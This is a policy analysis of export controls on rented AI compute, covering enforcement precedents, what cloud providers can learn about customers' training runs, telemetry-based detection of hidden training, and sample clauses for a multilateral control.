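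Providing cloud services has also led to at least one penalty. The German software company SAP, whose case appears in BIS's July 2024 enforcement casebook, admitted in 2021 that its cloud subsidiaries had let about 2,360 users in Iran use services hosted in the United States. SAP had also released software and updates to users in Iran thousands of times. It reported the violations itself and paid more than $8 million to settle with three American agencies. The settlement is a useful precedent for holding a company responsible for remote use, but it depended on the users being in a sanctioned country, which is much easier to establish than what they were doing with the software.

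### American staff leave Chinese chip plants

On 7 October 2022, BIS announced its restrictions on Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip plants, and they took effect five days later. According to news reports at the time, ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. The American toolmakers KLA and Lam Research withdrew staff from Yangtze Memory Technologies, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips.

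These companies acted within a week, and ASML at first did more than the notice required, since its instruction covered every customer in China. A year later, BIS exempted employees of companies from partner countries, which would have let many of ASML's staff resume work. The first reaction to a vague rule was therefore broader than the control BIS eventually wanted.

A week after the rule took effect, ASML told investors that it expected only a limited direct effect on its shipments in 2023. Despite the withdrawal, it could still send machines from the Netherlands, along with engineers who were not US persons.

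A similar notice about AI training would probably make large cloud companies reassign American engineers just as quickly, but it would do less to stop the training itself. A chip plant depends on the toolmaker's specialists to install and service its machines, whereas a customer that rents bare chips may need only a technician of any nationality to replace failed parts. In the Malaysian deal, the customer would lose the American engineer's help with tuning, and the training run might become slower or less reliable.

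### Few penalties under section 744.6 and Article 8

BIS brings many cases, and the contents page of its 2024 casebook lists more than 100, against individuals as well as companies such as Microsoft and FedEx. The page groups them by country and broad type of control, so it doesn't show how many involved section 744.6. It includes Griffith's case, which was a conspiracy to violate sanctions.

A settlement from September 2025 shows what makes an ordinary BIS case easier to prove. A company owned by the Russian businessman Albert Avdolyan had bought a private jet for $73 million. The jet flew from the Maldives to Moscow in March 2022, about two weeks after BIS began to require a licence for such flights, and stayed for 25 days. BIS had the serial numbers of the aircraft and its American engines, and flight records with dates and airports. It did not allege that the owner knew the rule. But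 BIS would have to prove knowledge to show that someone gave forbidden support under section 744.6, or that an operator needed a licence under section 744.24 to serve a Chinese company.

The owner and the company agreed to pay $374,474, about half of one percent of the jet's price. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The Malaysian rental was an estimated $3.5 million, so the maximum would be about $7 million if BIS used the rental price as the value.

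The same settlement states that every flight after the unlicensed one was a further violation, because the EAR forbid using an item after a known violation. BIS counted more than 70 later flights but charged only the first. If a Malaysian data centre operator knowingly began serving a Chinese customer without the licence that section 744.24 requires, BIS could likewise treat continued use of the chips as further violations.

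The European figures are even less informative about technical assistance. European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives these totals for dual-use controls in 2024:

| Measure | EU total, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Individual licences | 18,549 |
| Denials | 487 |
| Compliance audits | 1,353 |
| Reported infringements | 270 |
| Penalties or fines | 144 |
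| Staff who administer the controls (full-time equivalent) | 415 |

Individual licences include those for technical assistance and brokering, but the report doesn't give a separate number for either. The Regulation does require separate figures for surveillance tools, so the report lists 320 applications, 293 authorisations and 13 denials for them in 2024. The overall denials should include any refusals under Article 8, according to the EU's reporting guidelines as reproduced in Respectus' *EU*. The more detailed national data are in a separate staff document.

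Prosecutors convicted the Dutch engineer under sanctions law, so the case does not fill the gap. Amar thought they could have used export controls and probably chose sanctions "for technical reasons of Dutch criminal law". The sanctions test is also simpler because, unlike Article 8, it does not require prosecutors to show a forbidden end use.

### Compliance or weak detection?

One explanation for the small number of cases is that most people obey the rules. CyberPoint obtained licences for years and warned its staff not to work without them. The toolmakers stopped work within days of the October 2022 notice, before BIS had punished anyone for breaking it. Large employers have lawyers and depend on the same agencies for other licences, so they have reason to be cautious.

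The other explanation is that authorities rarely find out. The Dutch authorities learned about the engineer only because the two employers noticed the unauthorised access and reported it. Amar says such cases are rare because they are "extremely difficult for authorities to find and trace". Ho recruited experts for 19 years before the indictment, even though the experts travelled to China and received payments. The Emirati unit operated for almost four years after the managers lost the protection of CyberPoint's agreement.

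Compliance probably explains much of the lack of cases against large companies, and weak detection probably explains much of the lack of cases against individuals and small firms. The law is also narrow. Article 8 and section 744.6 both depend on knowledge or an official notice, so some harmful assistance would never appear in the statistics even if detection were perfect.

Reported EU infringements rose from 192 in 2023 to 270 in 2024. More companies may be breaking the rules, or more may be reporting violations, as Amar says they are in the Netherlands. Staffing was stable, at an average of about 15 people per member state. A team of that size can process applications and audit known exporters, but it has little capacity to look for undeclared assistance.

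For rented compute, the lack of penalties isn't good evidence that the existing rules work. Large American providers will probably obey a clear rule, as they did with Russia. The record gives much less reason to expect compliance from a small reseller in a country that doesn't enforce American law, and a customer with something to hide would go to that kind of reseller.

### Which features an automated rental keeps

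In each successful prosecution, identifiable people had given help over months or years and left a trail of contracts, messages, payments or travel. In the American cases against Griffith and the DarkMatter managers, an official or an employer had told them beforehand that they needed permission. A compute rental can lack most of these features, depending on how the provider sells it.

| Feature of the cases | Negotiated lease with managed training | Self-service rental |
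|---|---|---|
| People who give the help | Named engineers | Often nobody beyond routine support |
| Contract and payment | Negotiated terms and bank transfers | Standard terms, perhaps with a false identity |
| Travel | Optional | None |
| Records of the work | Messages, support requests and system logs | Mostly system logs |
| Evidence that the provider knew the purpose | Possible from staff messages | Unlikely without an outside warning |
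| Quick withdrawal | The employer can reassign staff | The provider can close the account |

The last row favours rented compute because a provider can cut off access partway through. Griffith could not take back his advice once he had given it, and the Dutch engineer's contact presumably still has the files. A provider that closes an account on day 60 of a 90-day run at least prevents the customer from doing the last month of training on those machines.

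When customers use compute remotely, investigators lose the clues that travel provides. A border officer or a visa office may notice an engineer who flies to a foreign weapons laboratory, but neither would see a customer in Shanghai log in to servers in Malaysia. The loss of the human helper matters more, because a rule based on knowledge depends on somebody knowing what the assistance is for. If a customer can open an account, start a run and download the weights without speaking to anyone, the provider may truthfully say that none of its staff knew what the model was for.

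An official warning can partly make up for that missing knowledge. If BIS used its power to inform under section 744.6, its notice would have the same effect on an American provider as CyberPoint's letters had on the managers. It would also come during the run, whereas prosecution usually comes years later.

Employers' reports are unlikely to be as helpful as they were in the Dutch case. ASML and NXP were the victims of the engineer's intrusion, so they had good reason to go to the police. A compute provider that reports its customer loses the customer's payments and may draw attention to its own conduct. A provider that depends heavily on a single customer, as Nscale did on ByteDance in 2025, has a strong reason not to ask what that customer is training unless the law requires it to.

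The Malaysian deal with the American engineer is closer to the old cases than to an automated rental. If the manager messaged the engineer on day 60 that the model was for a nerve agent, and the engineer kept tuning the run, prosecutors who later obtained the message would have strong proof that the engineer knew. They would also have a contract, a payroll record and a log of every change the engineer made. If the customer had rented only the same 1,000 chips and run the training itself, the logs might show only that the chips were busy for 90 days.

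## What can a cloud provider know about its customer and the customer's training run?

A cloud provider can usually find out who its customer is and how much computing the customer uses, but not what the customer's model is for. This is a problem for controls on services, because most apply only when the provider knows of a forbidden purpose or an authority has told it of one. Recent experiments suggest that a provider can tell training from other work quite reliably by measuring power draw, temperature and similar signals, but these don't show whether the model is a chatbot or a tool for designing weapons. American rules have tried to address this by making providers and chip sellers collect information, mostly about who customers are and how much computing is involved.

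### How much does a provider have to know?

Under Article 8 of the EU Regulation, a provider must notify if it is aware of a forbidden use. This seems to require actual knowledge, though member states can lower the standard to "grounds for suspecting". The EAR's definition of knowledge falls between these two standards, because it includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer that awareness from wilful avoidance of facts.

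These standards lead to different results when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a customer says it is training a model to design pesticides. The provider notices that the company paying the customer's bills has the same address as a chemical weapons institute, but doesn't ask about it.

| What the provider has seen | Awareness (EU) | Grounds for suspecting (optional for EU states) | Knowledge (EAR) |
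|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | No | No | No |
| The suspicious payment | Probably not | Yes | Perhaps, because the provider avoided asking |
| A message from the customer that names the weapon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Once an authority sends a provider a notice, the provider's own knowledge is irrelevant. Under both laws, the authority can send one even if a forbidden use is only possible.

Standards based on knowledge have a perverse effect, because a provider that monitors its customers closely is more likely to learn something that obliges it to act than one that never looks. The EAR's rule on wilful avoidance only partly corrects this, since it applies to providers that ignore warning signs, and a provider with few checks may never see any.

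### What the provider sees

A cloud provider knows from running its business who signed the contract, who pays, how many chips it has set aside and for how long. Heim and Egan point out that providers already measure each customer's usage for billing.

In the Malaysian deal, the contract sets an upper limit on the size of the run. If 1,000 H100s ran at their full 16-bit speed for all 90 days, they would perform about 7.8 × 10^24 operations, so the operator can rule out a run of 10^26 operations without monitoring the customer's activity.

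Network traffic reveals a little more. For the training run, about 30 terabytes of data enter the data centre and 140 gigabytes of weights leave it, whereas a data centre that serves a chatbot exchanges small messages with users all day. The operator can measure these volumes even if the customer encrypts its files. The IP addresses used to log in show roughly where the customer's staff are, unless they connect through another country.

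The model's purpose is much harder to see. In a bare rental, the customer brings its own data and code, and the provider normally has no reason to open either. Staff who do managed training see more, because they need to read the code to tune it. Even then, the training code for a pesticide model might look the same as the code for a nerve-agent model.

### Telling training from other work

A rule that applies only to training requires somebody to establish that training is taking place. In an openly negotiated lease, the customer will probably say so. Training is harder to establish when the customer claims to be running a finished model (inference) or doing something unrelated to AI.

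*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training using the sensors built into Nvidia's chips. The data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with nine readings taken every second, including power, temperature and memory use. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It recognised 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. At that rate, a provider with 1,000 chips serving chatbots would have about 30 false alarms at any moment. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more training.

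Over five rounds, the researchers disguised training in new ways and retrained the classifier to catch it. The classifier caught every kind of disguise it had already trained on. It detected between 43% and 87% of the hardest new disguises, which exploited inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. It detected at least 99.6% of disguises that involved several chips at once. The multi-chip result matters more for rented compute because a large run needs many chips.

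In the study's first scenario, the customer controls its own programs but not the machine's operating system, so it cannot falsify the readings. This assumption may fail when a provider rents out bare machines on which customers install their own operating systems.

A government that doesn't trust the provider needs measurements from outside the machine. Gargiulo and Kulp (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training is recognisable partly because power draw dips briefly each time the chip updates the weights.

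Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but it detected the fourth, which mixed small weight updates with ordinary use of the model, only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the dip in power raised this to at least 98%. All the tests used one chip, so the results may not carry over to other hardware.

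In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) propose using a single power meter for a whole data centre, since probing every chip in a large one would be laborious. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. Their method tracks this rhythm as it drifts. It detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

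A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a data centre that did no large training would set off about three false alarms daily. To avoid this, the researchers combine readings over a longer time and aim for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each training step, escaped detection for a full day in 13% of runs. In a small experiment, it also needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. That much extra computing would lengthen the Malaysian run from 90 days to about 174.

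These detection rates come from simulated power data, and the 93% comes from a model with only 30 million weights. The meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so some large batches of inference could set it off. It can't show which customer is responsible either. There is some real evidence that training and inference draw power differently. For example, *POLCA*, a study of cloud data centres that *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) appears to draw on, found that training left only about 3% of power capacity spare because the chips peak together, while inference left about 21%.

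Better classifiers would make a rule on training easier to enforce, but they would help less in enforcing section 744.24, which also covers inference. A provider would benefit more from a way to recognise the recommender systems that the section exempts, which none of the three experiments covered.

### The 2024 proposal on identifying customers

Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), an American provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, contact details, payment details and login IP addresses, and verify its identity before opening an account. The provider would also have had to identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who owned at least 25% of it or substantially controlled it. If an American provider had rented chips to ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, for example, it would have had to identify who owned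 or controlled the subsidiary, as well as the subsidiary itself.

Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks. A provider that knew a reseller had not fixed its failings would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

The second part of the proposal would have required providers to report any transaction that could result in a foreign customer training a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the security of the weights. Providers would have had 15 days to file it after the transaction, or after learning about it, which is fast enough for the report to be useful during a 90-day run.

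In one of the U.S. Department of Commerce's examples, an American company agrees to train a model that falls below the technical threshold. After training starts, the company has reason to believe that the model will meet the threshold, and the deal becomes reportable. If this happened on day 60 of a 90-day run, the report would be due by day 75.

The department left the exact technical conditions to later rules. If it had used the threshold of 10^26 operations from the executive order on AI, a run the size of the Malaysian one would have been far too small to report. The proposal would not have covered the Malaysian operator in any case, because it is not an American provider.

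The proposal appears never to have become a final rule. Revoking the AI order removed the main basis for the training reports, but the identification requirement also rests on the earlier cyber order, so the department could probably still revive that requirement.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's warning sign

BIS publishes a list of "red flags", facts that should prompt an exporter to ask questions. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) added one for companies that provide computing services. It applied when a provider helped to train a model for a customer whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside a group of favoured countries, if the model's weights were on the American control list.

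BIS argued that if the customer sent the weights abroad without the necessary licence, the provider would have "aided and abetted" a violation. The provider was therefore supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to get one. With this argument, BIS did not have to treat the computing itself as an export, and it got around the 2009 opinion, under which the provider was not normally the exporter of its customer's results.

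The rule also required chip buyers in the favoured countries who used one of its licence exceptions to promise not to rent the chips to customers from outside those countries for training such models, unless BIS gave permission.

Both measures depended on the weights being a controlled item. BIS (2025) gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but announced that month that it would not enforce it. Since the formal repeal in November 2026, no weights have been listed, so there is no unlicensed export of listed weights for a provider to aid.

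### Customer checks for chips sold to China

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 to China, but asked for information about who would use the chips remotely. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications that it would previously have presumed to deny. To qualify, the exporter must certify several things about the buyer and its customers:

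- Military users, military-intelligence users and companies on the Entity List will not get remote access to the chips.
- The buyer has described how it checks its customers, and the exporter has passed the description on to BIS.
- The exporter has listed the intended cloud customers that are located in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or that have a headquarters or ultimate parent there.
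- If the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its cloud customers will transfer weights trained on them to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS.

Read literally, the last condition would stop a Chinese developer from openly publishing a model it had trained on rented H200s, unless BIS agreed.

For most of 2026, an exporter that wanted case-by-case review under the rule for H200s going to a cloud company in Shanghai had to tell BIS which Chinese customers would rent them. During that time, exporters did not normally need a licence to sell the same chips to a Malaysian cloud company, so they did not have to submit a list of its customers.

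The exporter also relies on what the buyer tells it, and the list covers only the customers the buyer intends to serve at the time of the application. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications. BIS expected 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too little time to trace a cloud company's remote customers to their ultimate parents.

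### Shell companies, split contracts and resale

Each of these rules works only if somebody identifies the real customer. A shell company can hide its owner, and a customer can rent through a reseller instead of dealing directly with the data centre. Ownership thresholds leave gaps too. Five partners who each own 20% of a company would all fall below the 25% threshold in the 2024 proposal, although any of them with substantial control would still count as an owner.

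A check against the Entity List can miss a listed company's subsidiary. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 extending its controls to affiliates of certain listed companies, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027.

A customer can also split its work among several providers so that none of them sees the total. Heim and Egan suggest that providers report customers who are approaching a threshold. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection could then show which of those customers also rent heavily elsewhere, without revealing the providers' full customer lists. This would fail if the customer used a different company name with each provider, so it depends on good identity checks.

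Heim and Egan also propose that the government collect figures every six months on how much computing each region rents. A sharp rise in small rentals from one country could be a sign of splitting, or of companies renting abroad for minor jobs to free their own chips for training. Neither measure would identify the purpose of a particular run.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A customer's training data may contain personal information, and its code may reveal methods that competitors would like to copy. Even the size and dates of a run are sensitive, because a competitor could use them to estimate when a new model will come out.

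A provider can learn a good deal without looking at any content. Billing records already show usage, and Rahman and Tajdari's classifier doesn't need access to data, weights or training settings. They also discuss a more intrusive method that reads detailed performance counters, but it makes the customer's work take at least 13 times as long, so providers have a commercial reason to prefer the simpler readings.

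The reply is less convincing for fast external probes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals to recover a model's design, its weights and even users' text. But their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one in 256 samples. An inspector could therefore use a much slower probe, which would presumably reveal less, and a meter for the whole building should reveal even less.

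Identity checks can also affect people who pose no plausible risk. The 2024 proposal would have required identification for accounts of any size, including free trials. A foreign student trying a cloud server for an afternoon would have had to give an American company a home address and payment details. Providers with an approved anti-abuse programme could have applied for an exemption from these checks, but not from reporting training runs.

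Heim and Egan recommended identity checks only above a high usage threshold, partly to spare ordinary customers. They also warned that if the United States acted alone, customers might move to providers in less regulated countries. Privacy is a strong objection to checking every customer but a fairly weak one to checking a customer that rents 1,000 chips, because a company negotiating a lease worth millions of dollars normally has to identify itself anyway.

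### Purpose, identity or size?

The size of a training run is the easiest trigger for a provider to apply, because the provider knows the number of chips and the length of the contract before the run starts. An inspector can also compare those records with the hardware. But size is a poor measure of danger. Most large runs are commercial, while a weapons project that adapts a published model may need only a small cluster.

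Establishing a customer's identity takes more work, but businesses routinely check a customer's headquarters and owners. These checks make most sense above a size threshold, as in section 744.24, so that there are few enough customers to check properly. Providers should keep checking during the contract, since ownership can change and a reseller can take on new customers.

A cloud provider is poorly placed to judge what a customer intends to do with rented compute, but only a control triggered by intended use would cover a small weapons project run by a customer whose identity raises no concern. That control should therefore apply however little compute the customer uses. It should rely mainly on notices from authorities, since an intelligence service may know things about a customer that usage data can't show. The provider should still have to act on what its own staff learn.

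In the Malaysian deal, a trigger based on size and identity applies before day 1. A trigger based on purpose applies only to the weapons model, and only from day 60, when the operator probably learned of the purpose from a person rather than from the machines.

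## Could supplier states adopt a common control on compute services, and should they?

Supplier states could probably agree to forbid compute services for weapons of mass destruction, because they have already accepted most of the principle. A common licence for large commercial rentals is much less likely, because the groups that coordinate export controls decide by consensus and Russia takes part in the two most relevant ones. A smaller coalition could work if it included the countries that host the data centres, but two of those countries, Malaysia and Singapore, belong to neither group. A rule on weapons is worth having even if only a few states adopt it, but a licence for large rentals would be worthwhile only if the main host countries joined.

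### What states have already agreed

The UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), adopted that April out of concern that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction, binds every state. Paragraph 2 requires states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to develop or acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to outlaw assisting or financing such attempts.

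Paragraph 2 covers assistance even when no item is involved. A data centre that knowingly rents chips to a terrorist group to design a nerve agent is assisting the group in the ordinary sense of the word, so every country should already have a law against it. Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act of 2010 controls brokering and some other activities that could help someone make such weapons, so domestic law may require the Malaysian operator to stop.

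The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The customer in the Malaysian deal would meet that definition if it were designing a nerve agent on its own account, but perhaps not if it were working for a government. Paragraph 2 also calls for a prohibition rather than a licensing system, so it doesn't require anyone to get permission before starting a run.

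The resolution's provisions on export controls are less useful for compute. Paragraph 3 requires controls on brokering and on "funds and services related to such export and trans-shipment", with financing and transport as examples. *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), by the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, describes the aim as regulating the movement of items between countries. A bank that finances a shipment of centrifuge parts provides a service related to an export, but a data centre that rents out chips without moving them does not.

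The **Wassenaar Arrangement** is a group of 42 states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. EU law adopts and expands on its standards, according to SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm. Under the Arrangement's *Elements for Effective Legislation on Arms Brokering* (2003), members should require a licence from anyone who arranges a transfer of arms between two other countries. The state where the broker works issues the licence, whatever the broker's nationality, and each state may also control deals that brokers arrange elsewhere. Members should also keep records of licensed brokers and provide for criminal penalties.

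This text covers arms and related military equipment but not dual-use items, so it leaves out both AI chips and their rental. It does show that Wassenaar members can agree on rules for a service. They did so in 2003, when Russia was already a member, although the service those rules cover always ends in a delivery of weapons.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 participating governments, covers technical assistance through its definition of technology. Its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) define technology as specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, in the form of either technical data or technical assistance, such as instruction, training and consulting. An engineer who teaches a foreign laboratory to run a listed machine tool is therefore transferring technology, but a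 company that rents the laboratory computing power is not, because computing power isn't information about a listed item.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group also has a catch-all clause, under which members should require a licence for unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for use in connection with a nuclear explosive activity, a term that includes research and design. If the clause covered services as well as items, it would apply to renting out a cluster for bomb simulations. The change would take only a few words, but all 48 member governments would have to agree to it.

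Brokering has an even weaker status in the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 2013 the group asked Germany to draft advice on brokering and transit controls, and its annual meeting adopted that advice in 2014, according to the group's *Good Practices* page. Members use such papers as practical advice when they write their own laws.

### Japanese and Chinese law

Japan may already have the broadest legal power over services of any major chip supplier outside the United States. Article 25 of its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to provide listed technology to foreigners, and can require permission to arrange the sale or lease of goods between two foreign countries. These provisions have similar limits to the EU's, because computing power does not count as technology and rented chips do not move between countries.

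But the same article lets the government require permission for services in general when necessary to honour a treaty, contribute to international efforts for peace or, after a cabinet decision, protect Japan's security. Japan used the Act in 2022 to restrict accountancy and management consulting for Russian companies. It could probably restrict compute services without a new statute. The EU would have to amend its dual-use Regulation or adopt sanctions, and BIS would have to rely on a doubtful reading of the Export Control Reform Act.

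Under China's Export Control Law of 2020, controlled items can include services as well as goods and technologies. The law covers Chinese citizens and companies that supply controlled items to foreigners. It also forbids anyone to provide an exporter with finance, transport or an online sales platform if they know the export is illegal. China could therefore put compute services on a control list directly, whereas BIS had to attach its November 2026 control to the chip.

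China's most ambitious rule on assistance covers rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry barred Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to rare-earth mining, smelting, magnet-making or recycling abroad without permission. Like the American notice of October 2022 on chip plants, the rule applies to the country's own people wherever they work and covers a commercial industry without requiring proof of a weapons project.

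The ministry suspended the rare-earth rule in November 2025, during a truce in the trade dispute with the United States. The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, and it is unclear whether China has extended it. Even if it has, the rule makes it hard for China to argue that controls on assistance are illegitimate in principle.

### Four possible clauses

A common control could take one of four forms. Each of the following clauses is a simplified sample, and the listed country could be China or any other:

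- **Chip condition:** A licence is required to supply AI chips to a data centre, or to put chips already there to a new use, if the supplier or operator knows that the data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in a listed country.
- **Weapons catch-all:** Nobody may provide computing power, arrange it or help a customer use it without a licence, if they know, or an authority has told them, that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to the armed forces of a listed country.
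- **Size licence:** A provider needs a licence before it supplies any foreign customer, counted together with companies under the same ownership, with capacity for more than 5 × 10^24 operations in twelve months.
- **Country ban:** Nobody may provide computing power to a company headquartered in a listed country or to its subsidiaries, or arrange, finance or give technical help with such a service.

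The chip condition follows section 744.24 of the EAR, the American rule of November 2026. Other governments could not simply copy this rule. The EU Regulation, for example, has no general control on in-country transfers, so a European authority would need a new law to control a change of use in a data centre that already has its chips. A common version would still be of some use for new deliveries, because each supplier state could refuse chips to an operator that another had already turned down.

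The weapons catch-all closes the main gaps in Article 8, the EU's rule on technical assistance. It covers compute rental alone as well as expert help, whether or not the chips are on a control list, and it also covers resellers. For weapons of mass destruction, American law already has nearly the same rule for US persons, so the catch-all would change the law most in other supplier states.

The size licence has no close precedent. The sample threshold counts the operations the chips could perform at full 16-bit speed over the whole contract, so a provider can calculate the total before the run starts. The Malaysian deal, with 1,000 H100s for 90 days, comes to about 7.8 × 10^24 operations and needs a licence. So does the slower version with 750 chips for 120 days, which falls outside section 744.24. A rental of 1,000 chips for one day comes to about 9 × 10^22 operations and needs no licence.

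The threshold would catch the known large rentals quickly. ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway would pass it in about 11 days, and the capacity in Apex's agreement with Megaspeed would pass it in 31 hours. A customer could still evade it by spreading its work over several providers.

The country ban follows the EU's sanctions on Russia, but it applies according to where the customer is headquartered rather than where it is established. It is the simplest of the four for a provider to apply and also the bluntest, because it has no size threshold.

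| Clause | Trigger | Whom it binds | Proof needed | Main gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip condition | Size of the data centre's service to listed countries | Chip suppliers and data-centre operators | Customer's headquarters, and knowledge of it | Chips outside the supplier's jurisdiction | Delays to whole data centres |
| Weapons catch-all | Purpose | Providers, middlemen and engineers | Knowledge of the purpose, or an official notice | Projects that nobody detects | Low, except for cautious refusals |
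| Size licence | Amount of computing | Providers | Contract and ownership records | Split contracts and small weapons projects | Many harmless applications |
| Country ban | Customer's headquarters | Providers, middlemen, financiers and engineers | Ownership | Shell companies, and dangerous customers elsewhere | Lost trade and retaliation |

The next table shows how each clause would apply to the Malaysian deal if the United States and the Netherlands had adopted it and China were a listed country. In the first two columns of results, Malaysia has adopted the clause too.

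| Clause | Chatbot variant | Weapons variant | If Malaysia stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip condition | The operator needs a licence before day 1 | The same, and a licence for a chatbot would not cover the weapons work | American law still binds the operator, because the chips are American |
| Weapons catch-all | No licence | The operator must stop on day 60, and so must anyone else who knows | Only the Dutch reseller and the American engineer have to stop, if they know |
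| Size licence | The operator needs a licence before day 1 | The same, and the authority can revoke it on day 60 | Nobody needs a licence |
| Country ban | Forbidden | Forbidden | The reseller and engineer must stay out, but the operator can go ahead |

The last column matters most for a common control. Only the chip condition binds a Malaysian operator without Malaysia's cooperation, and only while the customer wants American chips. A service takes place where the provider is, so a rule on services needs the cooperation of the provider's government.

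### How other countries reacted to the American rule

Reactions to the November 2026 rule give some idea of which governments might cooperate. Hours after the announcement, two Singapore ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies", as Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. They added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' export controls. They did not say that Singapore would adopt a similar control.

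Singapore had some reason for resentment. Garekar points out that the rule creates two tiers of operator there, because local companies need licences for chips while American cloud companies are exempt. The exemption covers the five-country requirement but not rentals to Chinese companies under section 744.24. Singapore's home affairs ministry had also complained that American investigators did little to help its inquiry into server sales, despite repeated requests.

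Thailand was more accommodating. Its vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said the country was "prepared" and would look more closely at data centres because it did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it affected them. Both reactions appear in Ang (2026), *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*.

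Malaysia's position has been less clear. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply with the American rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Johari promised to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects once the requirements were clear. He also planned to ask Washington about licensing and about services to third parties, which is the question that matters for rented compute.

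By 1 December Johari was telling parliament that Malaysia lacked the records to enforce the rules. It had asked the United States for the names of companies that import advanced Nvidia chips (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia is a long way from licensing the people who rent chips in its territory, because it does not know who owns them.

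On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on chips that American companies make there, but not similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). His remarks concerned manufacturing and do not establish Malaysia's position on renting out compute, but they suggest that it would resist a clause that singled out Chinese customers. Five days later, Anwar called the restrictions quite worrying but under control for now, and asked ministers to assess their impact (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)).

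Companies mostly wanted to know what the rule meant. Serene Nah, Asia-Pacific head of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, stressed that it was "still an interim rule". In Malaysia, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for more guidance and support with American licensing.

China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for applying one country's law inside another (*中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制*, 2026).

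### What a common control would add

A control on the service would apply regardless of which chips a customer rented. A size-based licence in Malaysia would cover Alibaba's own processors, and the same clause in American law would cover chips in Virginia. Section 744.24 covers neither. A provider would also no longer gain customers by moving its contracts to a subsidiary in another participating country.

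A common control on compute services would also make better use of the provider's ability to cut off a customer. A government could approve a 90-day training run for a chatbot, ask for a report on day 30 and withdraw permission on day 60, before the final and most useful part of the run.

Another benefit of a common control is that supplier states could share their refusals. Since 1992, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have told each other when they refuse a dual-use export and have agreed to consult the refusing government before approving such a transfer, according to the group's own history in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). For compute, the notices would have to arrive within hours, because a customer refused by one provider can open an account with another the same day.

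### Chinese chips and other clouds

The most serious objection is that customers will switch to Chinese suppliers. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance already plan to move some of their spending to Chinese chips, and every extra restriction on rentals gives Chinese chipmakers more customers. A coalition can license Chinese chips in its members' data centres, but not in China. Over several years, a strict control could reduce the coalition's influence over Chinese AI. It could also reduce the coalition's information about Chinese AI, since a Malaysian operator can see how many chips its customer uses.

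This is a good argument against the country ban and a fairly good one against a low size threshold. It is much weaker against the weapons catch-all, which would exclude too few customers to support a chipmaker's business.
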